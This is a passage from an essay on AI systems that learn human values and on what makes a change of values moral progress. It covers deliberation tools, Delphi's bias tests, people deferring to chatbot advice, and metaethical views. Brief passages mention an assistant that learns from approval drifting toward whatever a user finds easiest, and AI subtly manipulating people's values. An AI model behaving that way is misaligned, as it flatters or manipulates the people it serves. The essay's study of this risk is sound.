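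One result does suggest that the procedure can identify values informed by experience. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, in 22 percent of these conversations, was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order, while its position by direct votes fell slightly. Perhaps people who had never faced the decision recognised the insight of those who had. But this is only one value in one scenario, and people can draw the wrong lesson from an experience.

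### Finding common ground

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger experiment in *Science* in 2024. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach legitimate agreement through free and reasoned discussion. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that might express common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The group sees the draft with the strongest predicted support. The members criticise it, and the system writes a new version.

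More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. The mediators were ordinary participants, so a professional might have done better. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The revised statements also took account of critics in the minority instead of just repeating the majority's view.

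People's preference for a statement reflects satisfaction, and the eight points measure agreement, but neither shows that anyone understood the question better. People may converge because they heard a good argument, because a tactfully worded draft obscured the point in dispute, or because they are tired of disagreeing. A group that agreed on a terrible policy would score as well as one that agreed on a good policy.

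Still, people can hardly improve their moral views without finding out what others think and why, and the procedure gives them a chance to do that. A simple way to test whether they take it would be to add a step where each participant writes the best case for the opposing view and people who hold that view judge whether it is accurate.

### Is opinion evidence?

Delphi and the moral graph both start from what people already think, and many philosophers would object that opinion polls aren't moral evidence. For much of history, most people with any say in the matter accepted slavery. A machine trained on their views would have learned that slavery was acceptable, and more data from them would have reinforced that conclusion.

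The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is likely to be right. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each person's chance is only 40 percent, that figure falls to about 2 percent. Majority voting therefore magnifies people's reliability or unreliability. A shared prejudice makes individuals unreliable and leads them to err in the same direction.

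But moral arguments, including the argument against slavery, have to start from somebody's judgements. Condorcet's calculation is a reason to care, as Rawls did in 1951, about whose judgements we collect and in what conditions. It is also a reason to keep a record of disagreements. If nurses and surgeons judge a case differently, one group may have noticed something that the other missed, and an average hides this. Language models can hide disagreement even more thoroughly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models' answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. Large models agree closely with the overall human preferences, but where people are split, say 60–40, a model can give the majority's answer almost every time.

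Learning people's values can also perpetuate old injustices. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for this with 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3 percent of cases. The failure rate was about 6 percent for descriptions of wealth and class, and the bias was strongest against people such as the poor and the homeless.

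When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failure rate fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the original failures may have accurately described a world in which people can't exercise their rights. But the drop also suggests a reply to the objection. The record of what people say includes their ideals, such as those in anti-slavery pamphlets, as well as their habits, so a machine trained on it may pick up material for criticising those habits. Someone still has to decide that the ideals should take priority, as Jiang and colleagues did when they treated any denial of a human right as an error.

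Writing a prejudice down makes it easier to deal with in one respect. Marta can delete the surname penalty from the model in a minute, while breaking the habit could take her years. But if she lets the model choose her tenants without examining it, it will apply the full €400 penalty to every applicant with a foreign surname, including those she would have accepted on a good day.

### When people stop judging for themselves

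Marta may also be tempted to leave the thinking to the machine. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2015 of "moral deskilling". People learn to judge well by making judgements and living with the results, so they may lose the skill if machines make the judgements for them. There is evidence of a similar loss in medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the clinics introduced an AI system that points out growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Other things may have changed at the clinics in the same months, and spotting a growth is very different from judging a moral question, but the doctors had strong reasons to keep this skill.

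People take moral advice from chatbots and don't seem to need reasons for it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that people who were advised on whether to sacrifice one person to save five followed the advice about as readily without an argument as with one. This was also true when the experimenters attributed the advice to a human moral adviser, so the problem isn't specific to machines. People may follow advice because it gives them an easy way to resolve a dilemma, and chatbots make advice available at any hour.

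Many people don't notice the effect. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found in a 2023 experiment with 767 Americans that ChatGPT's advice changed people's judgements, although 80 percent said they would have judged the same way without it. The people interviewed for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) may therefore have been less independent than they felt. They didn't regard an AI as the final authority on moral questions, and one of them described it as a soulless machine that calculates how many people to save.

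Influence would be welcome if it reliably led people towards better reasons. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked with one of two chatbots, one built to reason from duties and the other from consequences, and the study used 20 dilemmas to measure how their moral leanings changed. If chatbots with opposed principles can each win people over, a change of mind after such a conversation is not evidence of moral progress. High ratings for a chatbot's advice aren't evidence of progress either, because they measure how good the advice seems. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more thoughtful and correct than that of *The New York Times*'s ethics columnist.

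A defender of machine advice can point out that people have always deferred to priests, parents and newspaper columnists, and that deferring may lead them to act better. If a well-designed program chose Marta's tenants without regard to surnames, it would treat her applicants more fairly than she ever had, which would be a moral gain. But Marta wouldn't understand fairness any better, and she would be less able to notice if the program went wrong.

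People could also use such a machine to help them reflect, rather than defer to it. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* describes an assistant that has seen a woman help her family, so it suggests that she carry an old woman's shopping home. She has to decide whether the assistant has misunderstood her or whether her habit of favouring relatives is a bias she would rather lose. The essay warns that an assistant that learns from her approval may start to suggest whatever she finds easiest, and that a much more capable one may reason in ways she can't follow. It proposes letting two AI systems argue in front of her, although she might not be able to follow them either.

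Researchers could test whether people learn more from an assistant that questions them than from one that gives them answers. One group would receive a machine's verdicts on a series of moral cases. A second group would explain their own judgements to a machine, which would reply with a case that their reasons handle badly. A third group would have no machine. A month later, everybody would judge new cases alone and explain their answers to readers who didn't know which group they had been in. If the second group gave better explanations than the third, that would be evidence that they had gained moral understanding. If the first group gave worse explanations than the third, that would be evidence of deskilling.

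## When values change, what makes the change an improvement?

A person can learn to explain her moral views well and still end up with worse ones. To call a change of values an improvement, we need a standard, and the obvious ones are the values she had before and the values she has now. The change may be bad by her old values, but it will usually be good by her new ones. If we use the old values, people can improve only in ways they could already see the point of, but if we use the new ones, almost any lasting change is an improvement, including Petra's taste for angry clips.

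Consider three people whose values have changed:

- Hugo ate pork all his life. Then he watched a film about how farms keep pigs, and stopped.
- Ines packs boxes in a warehouse that has never made a woman supervisor. She wanted the job for years. She no longer does, and says that supervisors have miserable lives.
- Felix used to think modern string quartets sounded like people moving furniture. After two years of evening classes, he loves them.

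Many people would say that Hugo has learned something, Ines has given up, and Felix has found a new pleasure. It is surprisingly hard to justify judging them differently.

### Is there a truth for values to match?

Moral realists have the simplest answer. They think that people who make moral judgements are trying to report facts, not just expressing their tastes, and that such facts exist (Sayre-McCord 2013, *Realism, Moral*). If the suffering of pigs really is a reason not to eat pork, Hugo's new values are better because they are closer to the truth, whichever version of Hugo approves of them.

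A realist can also hold that the warehouse wrongs Ines whether or not she minds. That doesn't settle whether she should still want the job, since she may have good reasons not to. Moral facts help even less with Felix. A realist could call his change an improvement in the same sense only if some music were good regardless of what anyone enjoys. Many people who are sure that cruelty is wrong would hesitate to say that about music.

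Realism is attractive because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* points out, it is unclear whether we can make sense of moral progress or backsliding without an authoritative standard. But a standard is of little use to someone who can't tell whether he has met it. Suppose Hugo's brother watches the same film and decides that he used to be too soft about animals. If realism is true, at most one brother has moved closer to the truth, and we still have to find out which, if either.

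Sharon Street argued in 2006 that realists can't explain how anyone could find out whether a change in values is an improvement. Evolution shaped what people value by favouring whatever helped their ancestors leave descendants, such as caring more for one's own children than for strangers. If moral facts played no part in this process, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched them. Caring for their children would have helped our ancestors just as much if there were no moral facts, which counts against the realist reply that evolution favoured ancestors who detected such facts. David Enoch replied that survival is, by and large, a good thing, so creatures that evolved to value what helps them survive would end up roughly right. His reply assumes that survival is good, which is one of the values in dispute.

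### What a person's own values imply

Street thinks that things are valuable because people value them, not the other way round. She calls her view metaethical constructivism. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains it with Street's example of two simple organisms, one that values only its survival and one that values only its death. Both come across a plant without knowing it is poisonous. The first has a reason to leave the plant alone, and the second has a reason to eat it. Neither is wrong to value what it does, because it has no other value to judge by. People have many values, so any one value can be mistaken by the standard of the rest.

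The rules for checking a value against the others must not bring in further values, so Street takes them from what it means to value something. Suppose someone claims that she must be home by midnight, knows that the last train is the only way to get there, and sees no reason at all to catch it. According to Street, she is failing to make the judgement that she must be home, rather than making it badly.

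This works well for Hugo if he always thought it wrong to make animals suffer without a good reason, and never counted liking bacon as a good reason. Those values and the facts in the film gave him a reason to stop eating pork years before he saw it, so the change only seemed wrong by his old values. But if he had never cared about animals, his old values might have given him no reason to stop, just as an ideally coherent Caligula has no reason to spare his victims.

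Ines is harder to judge. She wanted both the job and peace of mind, and the two conflicted. Street's rule for such conflicts is to start from the values a person holds most strongly. Greif objects that this rule doesn't follow from what valuing is, since someone who puts a weaker value first still seems to be valuing something, only badly. He also describes a smoker who cares more about his health than about cigarettes, says "To hell with it!" and carries on smoking. The smoker is making a mistake if he still values his health more, but not if his values have changed. Greif argues that Street has no way to tell which is true, and the same goes for Ines's remark about supervisors. As with Eva's cake, there could be a mistake that observers can't identify.

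Greif's example of a former member of the Ku Klux Klan is more damaging to Street's theory. Suppose the man has learned no new facts since he left, and none of his values at the time counted strongly against joining. He now deeply regrets having been a member. On Street's theory he had no decisive reason not to join, so it is hard to see how his regret could be correct. Street could answer that he now has every reason to condemn his past, just as other people have every reason to stop Caligula. But then his conversion is an improvement only by his new values and a decline by his old ones, which is the difficulty we started with. Arruda argues that constructivists must explain moral progress just as realists must. Street's version of constructivism struggles to do so in this case.

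Kantian constructivists try to avoid the problem by finding values that every reasoning being is already committed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that they base moral obligations on our nature as rational agents, so the obligations bind everyone. If they are right, the Klan member was committed to treating people as equals all along, and his change corrected an error. Street doubts that reasoning alone commits anyone to such values.

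### How the change came about

Another approach is a procedural test, on which a change in a person's values is an improvement if it came through reasons that she could inspect and was free to reject. Hugo's change passes because he could find out who made the film, visit a farm, and go on eating pork if he wasn't convinced. Felix's passes too, because he could have left the class in any week and his teacher could point to things in the music that he hadn't noticed.

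Ines seems to fail the test. Nobody gave her a reason to stop wanting the job, and her view of supervisors changed only after the firm had passed her over many times. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explained what he called adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. These are wants that shrink to fit what a person can get, through a process she doesn't notice or control. Elster distinguished them from wants that a person deliberately trains herself to give up. If Ines had accepted that the firm would never promote her and decided to put her energy into something else, she would pass.

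Elster also suggested that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change, while preferences formed through learning persist. The warehouse could therefore test Ines's preference by offering her the job. If she took it happily, this would suggest that she had been protecting herself from disappointment. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because after twenty years she might be afraid of failing.

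Looking for a suspicious change will also miss people who never wanted more. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for decades. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and didn't promote them. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought that was how things were and would be. Nussbaum judges such lives by a list of opportunities that everyone should have, including health, education and some control over one's working life, rather than by how the person's wants arose. This lets her say that the kiln treated Jayamma badly, but she then has to defend a view of what is good for people, not only of how they should form their wants. People don't have to use the opportunities on her list, so Ines should have a fair chance of promotion but may turn it down.

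A procedural test checks whether a person reached her new values through free and informed reflection. It seems safer to treat the test as showing that the values are really hers, and that nobody has manipulated her into them, than as showing that they are better, since they could be worse. The most ambitious view is that whatever people come to value through such reflection is better. This view treats values like the outcome of a series of fair bets, which Rawls pointed out is fair however the money ends up, because there is no other standard for who should have it. But a man could read a racist pamphlet carefully, with good replies within reach, and still find it convincing. People also improve without examining any reasons, for example by becoming gentler after a serious illness.

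### Taylor's test

Taylor (1992), in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, compares two outlooks by examining the change from one to the other. In one of his examples, from physics, followers of Aristotle thought that nothing moves unless something pushes it, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. Later physicists, who thought that a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it, could explain both the cannonball's flight and why the Aristotelians had struggled with it. Nobody could give an equally convincing account of a change in the opposite direction. The change was therefore an improvement, even if a better theory would later replace the new one.

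Taylor thinks some changes are plainly improvements because they remove a contradiction, clear up a confusion or take account of something relevant that a person had ignored. His example is Pete, who screams at his parents and is arrogant towards his younger siblings. Pete vaguely feels that he deserves more because he is the eldest. Once he puts this feeling into words, he can't believe it, and he starts to behave better. He doesn't need a theory of what family members owe each other to know that he has improved, because he could hold the old belief only while he didn't recognise it.

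The same kind of argument can apply to a whole society. In the eighteenth century, people took their children to see criminals tortured to death. Taylor thinks they objected to causing pain, but they also believed that a terrible crime upset the order of the universe and that a terrible punishment helped to restore it, and this mattered more to them. When people stopped believing in that order, the objection remained and there was less to outweigh it. Taylor accepts that other things contributed to the change, but he thinks this part of it was rational.

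Hugo passes Taylor's test if he had been ignoring something he already cared about. He can explain that he used to eat pork because he never thought about the pigs. His old self could call him sentimental, but that wouldn't explain away anything in the film. Taylor would say that people who defend a bad practice usually share the principle that condemns it and rely on excuses, such as that pigs hardly feel anything, which we can test by argument. But someone who knows how pigs live and doesn't care at all has no confusion to clear up. Taylor admits that reason may be powerless when people's basic commitments are too far apart, though he thinks we should try it before assuming so.

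In Felix's case, the step is partly an improvement in perception. Taylor imagines walking into a room where he seems to see a pink elephant, so he rubs his eyes and looks again. If he still sees it, he trusts the second look because he knows that looking carefully reduces error. Similarly, Felix can now hear a melody return upside down where he used to hear only noise, and anyone who reads the score can check that the melody does return that way. But a critic could hear everything Felix hears and still find the piece dull, so better hearing doesn't prove that the music deserves his love.

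It matters what Ines has stopped wanting. Taylor separates goals that have no claim on us once we stop wanting them, such as strawberry ice cream, from goals we think we ought to have. Losing a goal of the second kind would make a person callous or blind to something important. Ines's wish for a particular job may be like wanting ice cream. If she has also stopped thinking that the firm owed her a fair chance, she has lost something more important, and Taylor's test gives no reason to call that a gain.

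The test is weak because people can describe almost any change as the end of a confusion. Ines might say that she used to mistake status for happiness, and people who join cults say similar things. Even Pete's case is open to doubt. His parents told a social worker that he felt cheated of his rights, and he later adopted their description. Perhaps they did treat him unfairly and he gave up, as Ines may have done. We therefore need separate evidence of the error. In Hugo's case, the film and a visit to a farm can provide it. In Ines's case, we could find out how supervisors live, and whether she already thought their lives were miserable before the firm turned her down.

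### Changes that nobody can judge in advance

All these tests are easier to apply after the change than before it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences can't be judged beforehand at all. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it and also changes their core preferences. Her main example is having a first child. Paul (2019) also imagines being invited to become a vampire. A friend who has already accepted tells you that you can't know what it is like until you become one.

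Paul thinks expected utility theory can't guide such a choice, because you don't know how good or bad the outcome would be for you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives one reply, which uses a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside is glad they did, though nobody can describe what they saw, and it seems rational to look. The reply works if the box merely contains something pleasant. But if looking also changes what people want, their gladness shows only that looking was good by their new values, and Petra would be glad in the same way that she had watched the clips.

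Felix's story suggests that we may not always have to choose blindly. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard used a student of classical music to show how people can work towards values they don't yet have. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the book describes someone who struggles to stay awake and attentive at symphonies because she wants to become a person who enjoys them. She can't give the full value of the music as her reason, because she can't yet appreciate it. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard calls her actual reason "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a better one and that she knows her present grasp of the value is defective. Thomason's review of *Aspiration* adds that such changes are usually gradual. For example, people who decide to have children have often spent years imagining it and watching other people's children.

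If Felix took the class for this reason, the change didn't go against his old values, because he already thought his taste was lacking and wanted his later self to correct it. This separates him from Petra, who never asked to enjoy angry clips, and from Ines, who never set out to want less. But a recruit to a violent gang may also think he is too soft and work hard to enjoy cruelty. To say that Felix is aspiring and the recruit is only corrupting himself, we must already know that music is worth loving and cruelty isn't. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's students have no real desire for what they pursue, only intellectual respect for it. Felix may simply have enjoyed one quartet a little and wanted more, and then Street could easily explain his reason.

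### Letting every self vote

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that we should treat a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, and choose what is best by a weighted sum of their values. With only two selves, the sum is

value of a choice = w × (value to the present self) + (1 − w) × (value to the future self)

where w is the weight of the present self. Suppose Felix, before his first class, values evenings of quartets at 2 and evenings of football at 6. If he takes the class, his future self will value the quartets at 9. If he doesn't, he will go on valuing football at 6. When both selves count equally, the class scores 5.5 and football 6, so he should stay with football. When the present self counts for only 0.3, the class scores 6.9 and he should take it.

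Petra valued a day of clips at −5 before the clips changed her and at 6 afterwards. She valued a day of reports at 2 as long as she stayed unchanged. With the same weight of 0.3 on her earlier values and 0.7 on her later ones, the clips score 2.7 and the reports 2. So the weights that favour Felix going to his class also favour the app showing Petra the clips. Pettigrew could give less weight to selves produced by manipulation, but he would first need a test for manipulation.

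Paul replied in 2022 that the method treats our future selves like other people, and that it assumes we can compare how strongly different selves want things. Pettigrew suggested a way to put different selves' values on one scale, but it remains disputed. A story by Derek Parfit shows why someone might refuse to count a future self at all. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit a fortune and fears he will lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as no longer existing. If the older man is happy with his money, a weighted sum will count his contentment in favour of the change the younger man dreaded.

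### What a list of preferences leaves out

In December 2025, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argued that models based only on preferences struggle to distinguish moral progress from arbitrary change. They use the example of slavery. When a society comes to reject slavery, a list of preferences shows only that people once ranked it above abolition and now rank it below. It doesn't show that they changed their minds because of a more general principle about human dignity. The same problem arises with the people in this section:

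| Person | Ranking before | Ranking after | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | Pork over beans | Beans over pork | He watched a film about farms |
| Ines | Supervising over packing | Packing over supervising | The firm kept refusing to promote her |
| Felix | Football over quartets | Quartets over football | He took a class |
| Petra | Reports over clips | Clips over reports | An app showed her clips |

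The rankings alone give no reason to treat any of these changes differently.

An economist could explain Hugo's apparent change of preference by describing the options more fully. Perhaps he would always have ranked beans above pork from a pig that had spent its life in a crate. If so, his preferences never changed, and he only learned what he was eating. Edelman and colleagues accept that preferences could represent some reasons in this way, but only with an impractically large number of distinct situations. The method also doesn't help with Ines if she knew all about both jobs from the start. Other fixes, such as ignoring choices made under addiction or without full information, rely on judgements that the ranking doesn't contain.

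So they are right about bare rankings. They propose "thick models of value", which would also represent what a value is about, what justifies it and how it fits with other values. One value might then improve on another by correcting an error or omission, which is close to Taylor's test, or by being more comprehensive and settling a conflict between two others. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might find that respect for the listener explains when each should come first.

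If a model like this recorded that Ines stopped wanting the job because she thought supervisors have miserable lives, we could check whether they do and when she began to think so. But we couldn't tell from the model whether her reason was a discovery or an excuse. Even if it was an excuse, she could sincerely say that contentment is a more comprehensive value than ambition, which would give her change the right form to count as an improvement.

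The example of slavery has the same difficulty. Slaveholders also had general principles, including theories about the natural ranks of human beings, so a model that recorded everyone's reasons would include theirs. To show that the change was progress, we have to show that their reasons were worse. Taylor's method can help. Some American states made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read, which makes little sense if the lawmakers believed their own claim that these people were incapable of learning. That is a good argument, but someone has to make and judge it. Edelman and colleagues want to avoid imposing one view of the good, so they rely on considerations that individuals or communities would use to judge their own values, but a community of slaveholders might judge badly.

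Proponents of thick models acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical. They list as an open question how to tell whether an AI system is helping someone think about her values or subtly manipulating her. Their main working example, the moral graph, records only that people thought a change made someone wiser.

### Does learning our values change what we should want?

Suppose a program's analysis of what Hugo buys and says indicates that he cares about animals' pain far more than he had realised, and he gives up pork as a result. The program has helped to change what he wants, but philosophers disagree about whether it could also have changed what he should want.

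A moral realist will say that it couldn't, at least about the pigs. If their suffering was a reason not to eat pork, it was one before the program existed. Taylor's test gives a similar answer, because an error must exist before anyone can correct it. Felix's case is a little different, since he now has a reason to go to concerts that he didn't have before he loved the music. A realist can accept this without thinking any basic truth about value has changed. It may always have been good for people to do what they enjoy, and Felix now enjoys something new.

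On the most ambitious procedural view, learning about our values can change what we should want. Two equally free and careful discussions could lead Hugo to different values, and what he should want would then depend on which values he reached. Pettigrew's method also allows such changes, but in a more limited way. If Felix learns that a class would give him a new love of music, his future self's values count towards what he should choose today.

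Street's theory allows the most change in a person's reasons. If the program only shows Hugo what his values already implied, he has discovered reasons he already had. But if its report leads him to adopt a new value or drop an old one, his reasons change too. Greif points out that this is true even when the values change by mistake. For example, the driver who cared nothing about the environment might come to care about it because she liked the false figure of 15 percent. On Street's theory, she would then have a new reason to save fuel.
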